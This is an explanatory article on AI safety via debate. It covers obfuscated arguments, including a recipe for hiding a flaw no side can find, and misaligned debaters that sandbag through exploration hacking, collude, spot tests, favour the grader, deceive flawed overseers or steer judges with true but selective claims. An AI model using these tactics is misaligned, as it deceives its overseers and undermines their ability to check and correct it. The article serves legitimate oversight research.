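Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team looked for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". They rejected a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why. Later they screened the judges, accepting only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

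In the early free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. In response, the team limited each new round to one disputed claim from the round before, until the judge decided the last and narrowest dispute. As a precaution, they let the dishonest debater choose each claim.

Ambiguity helped dishonest debaters more when disputes were narrow. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so water spills over the side of the tub. The claim is true if "its" means the ice alone, but not if it means the ice and the air bubble together, and the debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. The team therefore introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the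 opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its meaning in response. Human debaters can't be copied, so in one version a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed further repairs:

| How a dishonest debater could gain | New rule |
|---|---|
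| Make claims that are all true but misleading together | The debaters can argue about which answer the claims support |
| Return to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of its score |
| Claim 99.99% certainty where 98% is right, and so win 98% of the time | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of wins |
| Exploit claims whose truth depends on one another | Debaters give each probability on the assumption that earlier answers in the same argument are right |

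None of these rules fixed a problem that had already appeared in 2019. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes believed that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument that seemed to show one pipe would squirt farther, based on the Bernoulli principle that fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

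### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to follow. One step is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong because he solved the problem another way. The judge has time to check one step. Bob has to pick it at random, so he finds the flaw one time in 1,000. The other 999 times, the judge sees a correct step and sides with Alice.

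Debate is meant to spare Bob this search by letting him narrow down where the flaw is, as in the prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal. Halving 1,000 steps ten times would leave him with one. But if he has to guess each time which half contains the flaw, his chance of guessing right all ten times is one in 1,024, no better than picking a step at random.

Bob could present his own solution instead, but if it is also long, Alice can reply that it must contain a mistake she can't locate. An honest debater with a sound argument of 1,000 steps looks almost the same to the judge as a dishonest one with a flawed argument. In both debates, one side defends a complicated case, the other insists that it contains an error, and the step that the judge checks is nearly always correct. If half of all such arguments are sound and half contain one flaw, one successful check raises the chance that an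 argument is sound from 50% to 50.03%. After 100 successful checks the chance is 53%, and after 900 it is only 91%.

A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody has shown a flaw will reward liars. The judge can avoid this by rejecting every long argument, but will then also reject true answers that have no shorter justification. Barnes has said that this loss of true answers was always the difficulty, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate, one proposed solution, also loses true answers when the honest arguments for them are too delicate.

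Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. Such an argument may be short, or robust enough to survive many errors. For example, if a conclusion rests on 1,000 pieces of evidence and is wrong only when at least 300 of them are, ten random checks will expose a wrong conclusion at least 97% of the time. They believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. Experts can often be rightly confident in an answer because of intuitions built up over years, yet be unable to write out a justification that a layperson could check.

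### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe in formal logic, where "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater knows to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She defends each assertion in the same way, using new statements whose truth nobody knows. For A, she picks B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if B implies A, then A". Every round doubles the number of assertions, and exactly one is still false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, about as many as in the example above, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

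In physics the method is looser. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that is probably true if their answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest expert would say. After repeating this many times, the debater has either arrived at a true claim or collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked on every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look very different. When they began to map two honest arguments, less than half of each took about 30 statements, and the largest disagreement over any final statement was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

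They supported these conclusions with worked examples but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In 2025 Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Barnes also thought the recipe might not work for every claim, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The 2020 debates are good evidence that the problem can occur, but they don't show how often it would occur.

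One reader suggested that the honest debater should argue that the opponent's case is obfuscated. But an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend, such as a feeling, after many physics problems, that a certain approach will get messy. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores another remedy, in which Bob gives Alice a related problem built around an answer he already knows. If she can't solve it, the judge has reason to doubt that she knows the answers to her own subproblems. This works for some kinds of problem but not others.

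### What the search had that an average lacks

The discovery supports learning by experiment. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. The experiments showed that a dishonest human debater could often create this situation in ordinary language, on questions from a popular physics book, and that the result was hard to tell from honest argument. Nobody could have predicted this from the early theorems, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

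But the OpenAI team was not hill-climbing on judge accuracy. Its debaters were trying to win dishonestly, its rules let them choose the topic, and the team tried to explain dishonest wins. A team that compared only average accuracy could have run as many debates and missed the problem.

Suppose a team finds that judges are right in 80% of debates and 70% of consultancies, and reports the ten-point advantage as a success. Suppose also that obfuscated arguments cause a quarter of the errors in debate. A rule that eliminated these arguments would raise accuracy only from 80% to 85%, and the team would need about 900 debates under each set of rules for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is far more than Michael and colleagues or Carro and colleagues collected from people. The team might well try the rule, see no significant gain and discard it.

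A deliberate search needs far fewer debates. A dishonest debater with a trick that wins half the time has a 97% chance of winning at least once in five attempts. Because the team expects judges to be right nearly every time, one wrong verdict is enough to make somebody read the transcript and ask what went wrong.

### Barnes and Irving on later experiments

Barnes and Irving discussed this difference in June and July 2025, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate. Barnes admired the technical work but did not think that the new protocol solved the examples from 2020, or that the work should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The remaining hopes, in Barnes's view, were that obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, or that researchers might find a protocol that reveals whether the debaters would know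 where a flaw was if one existed.

Irving agreed, and said that follow-up experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Irving thought that, as a result, too little experimental work had gone into the details of the problem. Barnes replied that experiments should use better informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply, and should test whether the judge "got the correct answer with very high reliability" instead of whether debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. A study designed to show a significant margin needs many debates, so each one has to be quick and shallow. Irving answered that this high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones.

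Barnes's reply shows why running more debates to gain statistical power could make things worse. Ten thousand short debates would measure average accuracy very precisely, but they might not include any argument long enough to hide a flaw.

High reliability is hard to prove, however. Even 300 debates without a wrong verdict would be consistent with an error rate of about 1%, and few teams could run that many hour-long debates between experts. The 2019 target itself allowed almost one wrong verdict in ten. The standard is therefore more useful for exposing failures than for certifying that none are left. Once a team has found a failure, it can still use averages to measure how much a new rule reduces it.

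### Why debates about stories would not show it

Michael and colleagues reported that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates about science fiction stories. They pointed out that their debaters could quote evidence and answer the judge's questions, while the OpenAI team had used tricky questions to find the limits of debate.

The stories averaged about 6,300 tokens, or somewhat under 5,000 words, and both debaters could read all of them. If one debater claims that the captain never left the ship, the other can quote the sentence where he leaves. The human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Because so few steps separate the evidence from the answer, an honest debater who knows that the answer is wrong can usually say why. A dishonest debater in a free-form debate also has easier options than obfuscation, such as being ambiguous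 or changing the subject.

These questions also can't be used to test for very high reliability. Michael and colleagues estimated that even ideal judging would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. They also acknowledged that their dishonest debaters might have missed strategies that would have fooled the judge.

Early model debaters were also worst at lying in the subjects where long arguments come most naturally. On exam questions and algebra problems, the models of 2024 found it very hard to write a persuasive proof of a wrong answer, and often admitted the error. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* recommends the story questions partly because models seldom conceded when defending wrong answers to them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that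 debate's advantages over ordinary human feedback appear when models have a large, complex space of possible outputs to explore, and experimenters have found it hard to choose suitable tasks.

### Datasets that could show it

To test for obfuscated arguments, an experimenter must know where the flaw is, and neither debater can know. Existing collections of flawed solutions meet only the first condition. In Recchia and colleagues' FindTheFlaws, for example, the solutions in law, surgery and Lojban are 10 to 13 sentences long, so a capable critic can examine every sentence. Recchia and colleagues expect obfuscated arguments to put more pressure on debaters as questions get harder.

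Pfau proposed questions about whether a textbook proof uses a certain theorem. These would test the honest side by measuring how often a debater who is right can find a robust argument. In 2025 Irving said that the UK AI Security Institute hoped to build datasets that probe obfuscated arguments and to start more experiments with people. Guan and Hou planned hidden-flaw tests that would use deep trees of claims.

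Experimenters can easily make such questions from number theory, based on an illustration that Barnes and Christiano used. The experimenter multiplies two very large primes and gives both debaters the product. Alice claims that the product is prime because it has no factor up to some number X and none between X and the product's square root. Bob can use a quick test to find that the number is not prime, but to say which of her claims is false he would need to know roughly where the smaller factor lies, which the experimenter knows from having chosen the primes.

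Barnes and Christiano noted a weakness in this example. An honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so Alice's failure to find a factor means little. A protocol could be adapted to handle factoring and still fail on physics. These questions would work better as a first check of whether a proposed rule helps at all when Bob really can't find the flaw.

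### The evidence from language models

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown language models winning debates with obfuscated arguments. This is weak evidence that they can't, because hardly any experiment could have shown it. Guan and Hou's small models never learned to play well enough to test it. The code and puzzle experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* did not test long arguments either, since the critic's first message produced most of the benefit. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still described obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work.

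The critics that learned to bluff in the 2026 training experiments won because the judge could not tell a false objection from a real one, and a better judge might have stopped them. With an obfuscated argument, by contrast, the judge can check a step perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict, so a better judge does not help unless it can also check many more steps.

Researchers could look for obfuscated arguments directly instead of waiting for accuracy to fall. When Bob faces one, he is confident that the conclusion is false but thinks that each step is probably true. Before each debate, researchers could ask him how likely the conclusion and each step are to be true, and count how often he gives the conclusion less than a 10% chance and every step at least a 95% chance. Those beliefs are consistent only if the argument has at least 18 steps, so short debates would never produce them.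 If the count rose as Alice trained, it would warn researchers even while Bob was still winning by other means. This check needs no answer key, but it works only if Bob reports what he believes, which a critic trained purely to win may not do.

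## What cooperative debaters can reveal about misaligned ones

A critic trained only to win may hide what it believes, but its developers know what it is trying to do. A misaligned debater pursues an aim its developers did not intend, and winning the debate may not serve that aim. No published debate experiment appears to have used a model known to have developed such an aim on its own. Researchers therefore have to use the behaviour of debaters they can make or instruct to predict how well a protocol would work with a misaligned one.

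### Five kinds of debater

| Debater | Failures it can expose | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperative model that researchers assign to the wrong side | The judge falls for a competent case for a false answer | Tricks that only long practice against the judge would turn up |
| A model trained to win | Judge hacking, and loopholes in the rules that earn reward | Deviations that cost the debater reward |
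| A model prompted to mislead | The protocol rewards an open attempt to deceive | Aims that the model conceals, or that survive training |
| A model trained to have a bad aim | The aim survives debate training, or leads the debater to hold back or help its opponent | Anything peculiar to aims that arise by themselves |
| A model that has a bad aim unprompted | Any of these | Whatever it conceals, perhaps including the aim itself |

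Most experiments have used cooperative models with assigned sides. They provide stronger evidence when the judge is fooled than when it isn't. If a model that argues for a falsehood on request can fool the judge, a misaligned model probably can too. But if the cooperative model fails, the judge may be hard to fool, or the model may have lied badly.

Training a model to win removes some of that doubt, because the model searches for any strategy that works. In Google DeepMind's training runs, for example, the proposer wrote approving comments in the judge's voice without being told to. But this training finds only strategies that earn reward, so it reveals little about a debater that would give up reward for some other purpose.

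### Whether assigned liars hold back

Lying means asserting something you believe is false, but experimenters who assign a model the wrong answer seldom check what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the models' beliefs before the debates. They asked four language models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times, then again in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated both sides of these questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

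All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Yet when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for and against that model's own view, it usually preferred the arguments against. It found them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence.

Carro and colleagues read the win rates as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain them. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of simultaneous debates, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs mattered a great deal. Commercial models learn from similar data, so the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions more often than not. Debaters would then win more often when arguing for the side they believed, even with weaker arguments, which would explain why GPT-5 preferred their arguments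 for the opposite side.

Whether debaters assigned to lie understate the danger from misaligned ones depends on which explanation is right. If false claims are harder to defend, a misaligned debater would also find them harder to defend. If the judge already agreed with the debaters, the result has little bearing on lying. But if models argue half-heartedly for false claims because their developers trained them to be honest, a misaligned model might argue with full effort. Suppose a judge is right in 76% of all debates, and in a fifth of all debates the liar argues so weakly that the judge is always right. The judge is then right in only 70% of the remaining debates, and 70% would be the better estimate of the judge's accuracy against a willing liar.

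Experiments with answer keys can also miss a debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer it defends. Carro and colleagues could not measure judge accuracy because their questions had no correct answers, and they describe their measure of belief as relatively weak.

They also let the models choose sides after describing a judge who leaned the other way. The models often abandoned their own view for the judge's, which they rarely did when they knew nothing about the judge. Irving and colleagues had hoped that letting debaters choose sides would spare them from arguing against their beliefs, but these models, which had no debate training, gave up their beliefs to please the judge.

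### What a clean record can prove

The main objection to learning about misaligned debaters from cooperative ones concerns sampling:

1. A benchmark measures how debaters behave in a sample of debates.
2. The sample is a guide to other debates only if the debaters behave the same way in them.
3. A misaligned debater can choose when to behave differently.
4. Therefore even a perfect record in the sample does not limit how often such a debater will fail elsewhere.

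A team that runs 3,000 debates and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for debaters that behave like those in the sample. A different debater might argue honestly in every test, then deceive the judge in one debate out of ten once it believes testing is over. It would produce the same 3,000 clean debates, but its failure rate after testing would be 100 times that limit.

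Developers can weaken the third premise by drawing their checks at random from real work, so that the debater can't tell which debates they will examine. This works only for questions that somebody can check. A capable debater can probably tell that a competition problem has a known answer and that a plan for a research programme does not, so developers will find it hardest to hide tests among the questions for which they most need debate.

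Models sometimes recognise tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example in which GPT-5.5 noticed a conflict between what users wanted and what a grader would reward, took this for a test, and wrote the code that users would prefer. The paper's examples are hand-picked, so they show that this happens but not how often.

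Even if a limit on the average failure rate holds, a misaligned model can still choose when to fail. Buhl and colleagues rely on an average only in low-stakes settings, where serious harm would take many bad actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, errs on 0.1% of them on average, and would need ten bad actions in a run to sabotage a project. If its errors fall at random, it makes about one per run and almost never ten. But an agent that made ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others would have the same average and sabotage a tenth of its projects.

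Resetting the datacentre between runs would not rule this out, because each copy of the agent could decide at random whether to misbehave. Buhl and colleagues' sketch adds a check: a version of the model debates the finished research paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. This helps only with errors that debate can catch.

### Debaters that do not try to win

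Debate theory assumes that both sides are trying to win. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that never uses some good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them.

This can work because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour the model tries. Suppose Bob knows of a flaw in Alice's solutions and mentions it in one debate out of fifty. He wins more often when he does, so training makes him mention it more often. If he never mentions it, training has nothing to strengthen, and he keeps losing debates he could have won. Jang, Falck and colleagues conclude in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that this is a possible failure of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable models.

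An observer cannot tell whether Bob is holding back or is not capable enough to find the flaw. Tests with cooperative critics cannot distinguish these cases, because a cooperative critic reports the flaws it finds. Roger hoped that debate would work even on scheming models, but this depended on training that explores the available strategies, and exploration hacking would prevent that exploration.

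Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for reward that a debater is passing up. Developers could sample many arguments from a model they trust and see whether any would have earned more than the debater's own, though this would work only if the trusted model were capable enough to find the missing argument. They could also freeze Alice and train Bob for longer. If Alice kept her reward, that would be some evidence that she had not been holding back, but she would also keep it if Bob were avoiding his best arguments, so developers would probably need a separately trained Bob as well.

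### Debaters that help each other

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without zero-sum rewards, debaters have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. Zero-sum rewards are meant to remove that incentive, but they can do so only if each debater wants reward for itself.

Suppose Alice and Bob both want the judge to approve a flawed piece of code. Bob has an 80% chance of winning if he attacks the code and a 20% chance if he holds back. Holding back lowers his expected reward by 0.6 and raises Alice's by the same amount, so their combined reward doesn't change. Two copies of one model seem especially likely to share such an aim.

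*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies how well weaker judges can oversee stronger debaters. It acknowledges that its results assume both sides faithfully engage in an adversarial debate, whereas advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge.

Training works against collusion because it rewards each role separately. Bob gets more reward for exposing Alice's error than for keeping quiet, so a few lapses could be enough for training to end the collusion. Collusion can therefore survive training only if the debaters also avoid trying the moves that would earn more reward. Debates that developers run after training, only to check a model's work, don't create this pressure.

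### Training against an instruction to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training would correct models that began by trying to mislead. They told Alice to give wrong final answers. In one experiment they also told Bob to steer the judge to the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones. At first the models largely obeyed. Alice jumped to answers that her own working did not support, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Bob missed blatant errors or accepted faulty mathematics.

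Training then overrode the instruction. Alice began with much lower accuracy than usual but reached a similar peak, and by late in training her behaviour was indistinguishable from that of an Alice with the ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues estimate that, without a critic, learning to ignore the instruction took her about 20% of the training steps. They think she dropped it because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

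The override also happened without Bob, so it is not a benefit of debate. But debate kept the judge more reliable afterwards, as it had with the ordinary prompts.

Bob's case is less reassuring. With the weakened judge, the Bob told to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing him. Alice's answers improved about as much as they did against an ordinary Bob, but the verdicts were worse. Training removed Bob's dishonest defenses of incorrect solutions but not his dishonest attacks on correct ones, probably because he loses reward when he defends an incorrect solution but gains it when he gets the judge to reject a correct one.

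Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test and leave the study of misaligned behaviour learned in training for future work. A prompted model probably has no reason to keep following its prompt once the reward discourages it. It also sometimes gives correct solutions despite its prompt, which training can then reinforce. A model with its own aim might keep that aim while giving whatever answers training rewarded.

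### Starting before the models collude

In a post about the same study, Kenton and colleagues agree that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying as hard as they can to win, and they accept that models which are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude. They therefore propose starting debate training with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and training them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". Only after this training would they use full debates to catch bad behaviour in deployment.

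On this view, debate is mainly useful for preventing misalignment. Suppose a coding agent discovers that it can get full marks by altering the tests. If this keeps earning reward, the agent may learn the more general lesson that the end justifies the means. A critic that points out the altered tests removes the reward before the agent learns that lesson. Cooperative debaters would then be the right ones to study, because they resemble models at the start of training.

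The argument is a good reply to the objection that experiments with cooperative models are irrelevant, but it holds only locally. Small changes to one debater at a time are unlikely to produce collusion, because the first debater to collude loses reward. But a model may stop being cooperative after thousands of updates, especially if it is learning other things at the same time. Developers also have to know that the model was cooperative at the start, and it may already have had a lot of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

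### Siding with the grader

Experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that such training can change what a model pursues. They studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it expected the grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, to reward. The two can't be told apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

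To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
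|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it read any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so by default it behaved as if the grader rewarded finishing.

The same trend appeared with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences during training, while how it chose between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. In a separate experiment, an open model that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

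These results come mainly from coding, the strength of the trend varied between tests, and the o3 versions lacked the safety training that released models get. Still, nobody told o3 to favour the grader, so its behaviour is better evidence about aims that arise unprompted than the behaviour of a model following a bad instruction.

A debate judge is also a grader, and a model that wants the judge's approval meets one requirement of the theory because it tries to win. It has no reason to hold back or let its opponent win. Problems can arise when the judge is wrong or absent. Google DeepMind intends to deploy Alice's first answer without a debate, and a model that had learned only to please the judge might then behave differently. Buhl and colleagues would continue debates and retraining during deployment, which keeps a judge in place. Højmark and colleagues add that some models might seek approval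 only to protect another aim, and would stop once the grader could no longer influence them.

Judge accuracy would not reveal any of this in a test where the judge is nearly always right. Researchers could apply the same method to debaters by teaching one copy of a critic that the judge rewards honest concessions and another that the judge rewards only attacks, then measuring how differently the two treat correct solutions. A large difference would mean that the critic's honesty depends on what it has been taught the judge rewards.

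### Paying a model to fool its overseer

Another way to go beyond cooperative models is to reward a model for deceiving its overseer. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. One player gives a clue, and a program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guesses a bad word. The score is the number of good words guessed, out of six. The clue-giver was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained to earn a high score from an overseer.

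The overseers were short programs with deliberate flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words. A biased overseer looked at every word but halved the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words. In some runs, a critic trained alongside the clue-giver helped the overseer. It claimed that the guessing program would pick a particular bad word before one of the good words the clue targeted. The overseer then had only to check these claims, much as in a single-turn debate.

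Some clue-givers also had an adversarial incentive, which paid them more if the overseer's score was high while a flawless overseer's score was low:

| Overseer | Help | True score, no incentive to deceive | True score, with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | none | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Negligent | critic | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased | none | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Biased | critic | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The critic improved the negligent overseer's result by only 0.17 words with ordinary clue-givers, but by 1.14 words with clue-givers that had a reason to deceive. A team that hill-climbed on the result with ordinary clue-givers might have dropped the critic to save computing power. The overseer would hardly have noticed the deception. When it ignored just one bad word and had no help, the incentive to deceive lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's own estimate by only about 0.05.

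A critic can't correct a biased overseer, because the overseer still has to compare the words and gets the comparison wrong. When the experimenters used a simple search program that sampled many clues and kept one with the highest reward, the true score against the biased overseer fell to 1.16 with or without a critic. The table shows that the trained model's true score under the incentive was much higher with a critic than without one, but the model had probably just not found the best ways to exploit the bias, and a weak adversary can make a protocol look robust in a test.

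The study is small, and a word game with four bad words is much simpler than a research paper. Only the clue-giver had an incentive to deceive, and the critic worked as intended, so the experiment provides no evidence about collusion. It is an early trial of a broader proposal that developers should test their oversight with deliberately adversarial models before relying on it.

### True verdicts with a hidden purpose

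All these tests look for wrong verdicts or wrong answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debater can pursue a hidden aim without causing either. Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Many true arguments would show this, and a debater who also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose the ones that suggest it. The judge hears only accurate statements and reaches the right verdict, but also concludes that poor maintenance is to blame, which the opponent had no reason to contest.

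Holland and colleagues work this out for a theoretical protocol in which Alice reports a probability at each step of a long computation and Bob can challenge any report that is too far off. If Alice shifts every report slightly in a direction that depends on a hidden fact, each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, and her chance of winning barely changes. The information her reports carry about that fact grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift.

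The danger in this model is slight because the shifts that the proof guarantees to be safe from challenge are smaller than one part in 2,400. If the steps are evenly balanced between two outcomes, Alice would need on the order of a million rounds to reveal one yes-or-no fact. Debaters who write in ordinary language may have far more freedom because they choose whole arguments, but Holland and colleagues did not test any language models.

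They also propose a partial remedy that lets Bob challenge a steady drift across many rounds as well as a single bad report. Checking 100 rounds together can detect a shift about ten times smaller than checking one round can. Honest debaters with a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time, while debaters with a detectable drift would win less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the proof covers only steady drift.

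Buhl and colleagues noticed a related gap in their safety case: a debate about whether a paper contains false claims might pass a paper whose claims are true but subtly misleading. Raising judge accuracy to 100% would not close this gap, but experimenters could at least measure it by asking judges about related matters before and after a debate. For example, if judges who read debates about the bridge's safety also change their minds about who is to blame, the debaters have influenced their views on questions beyond the one being debated.
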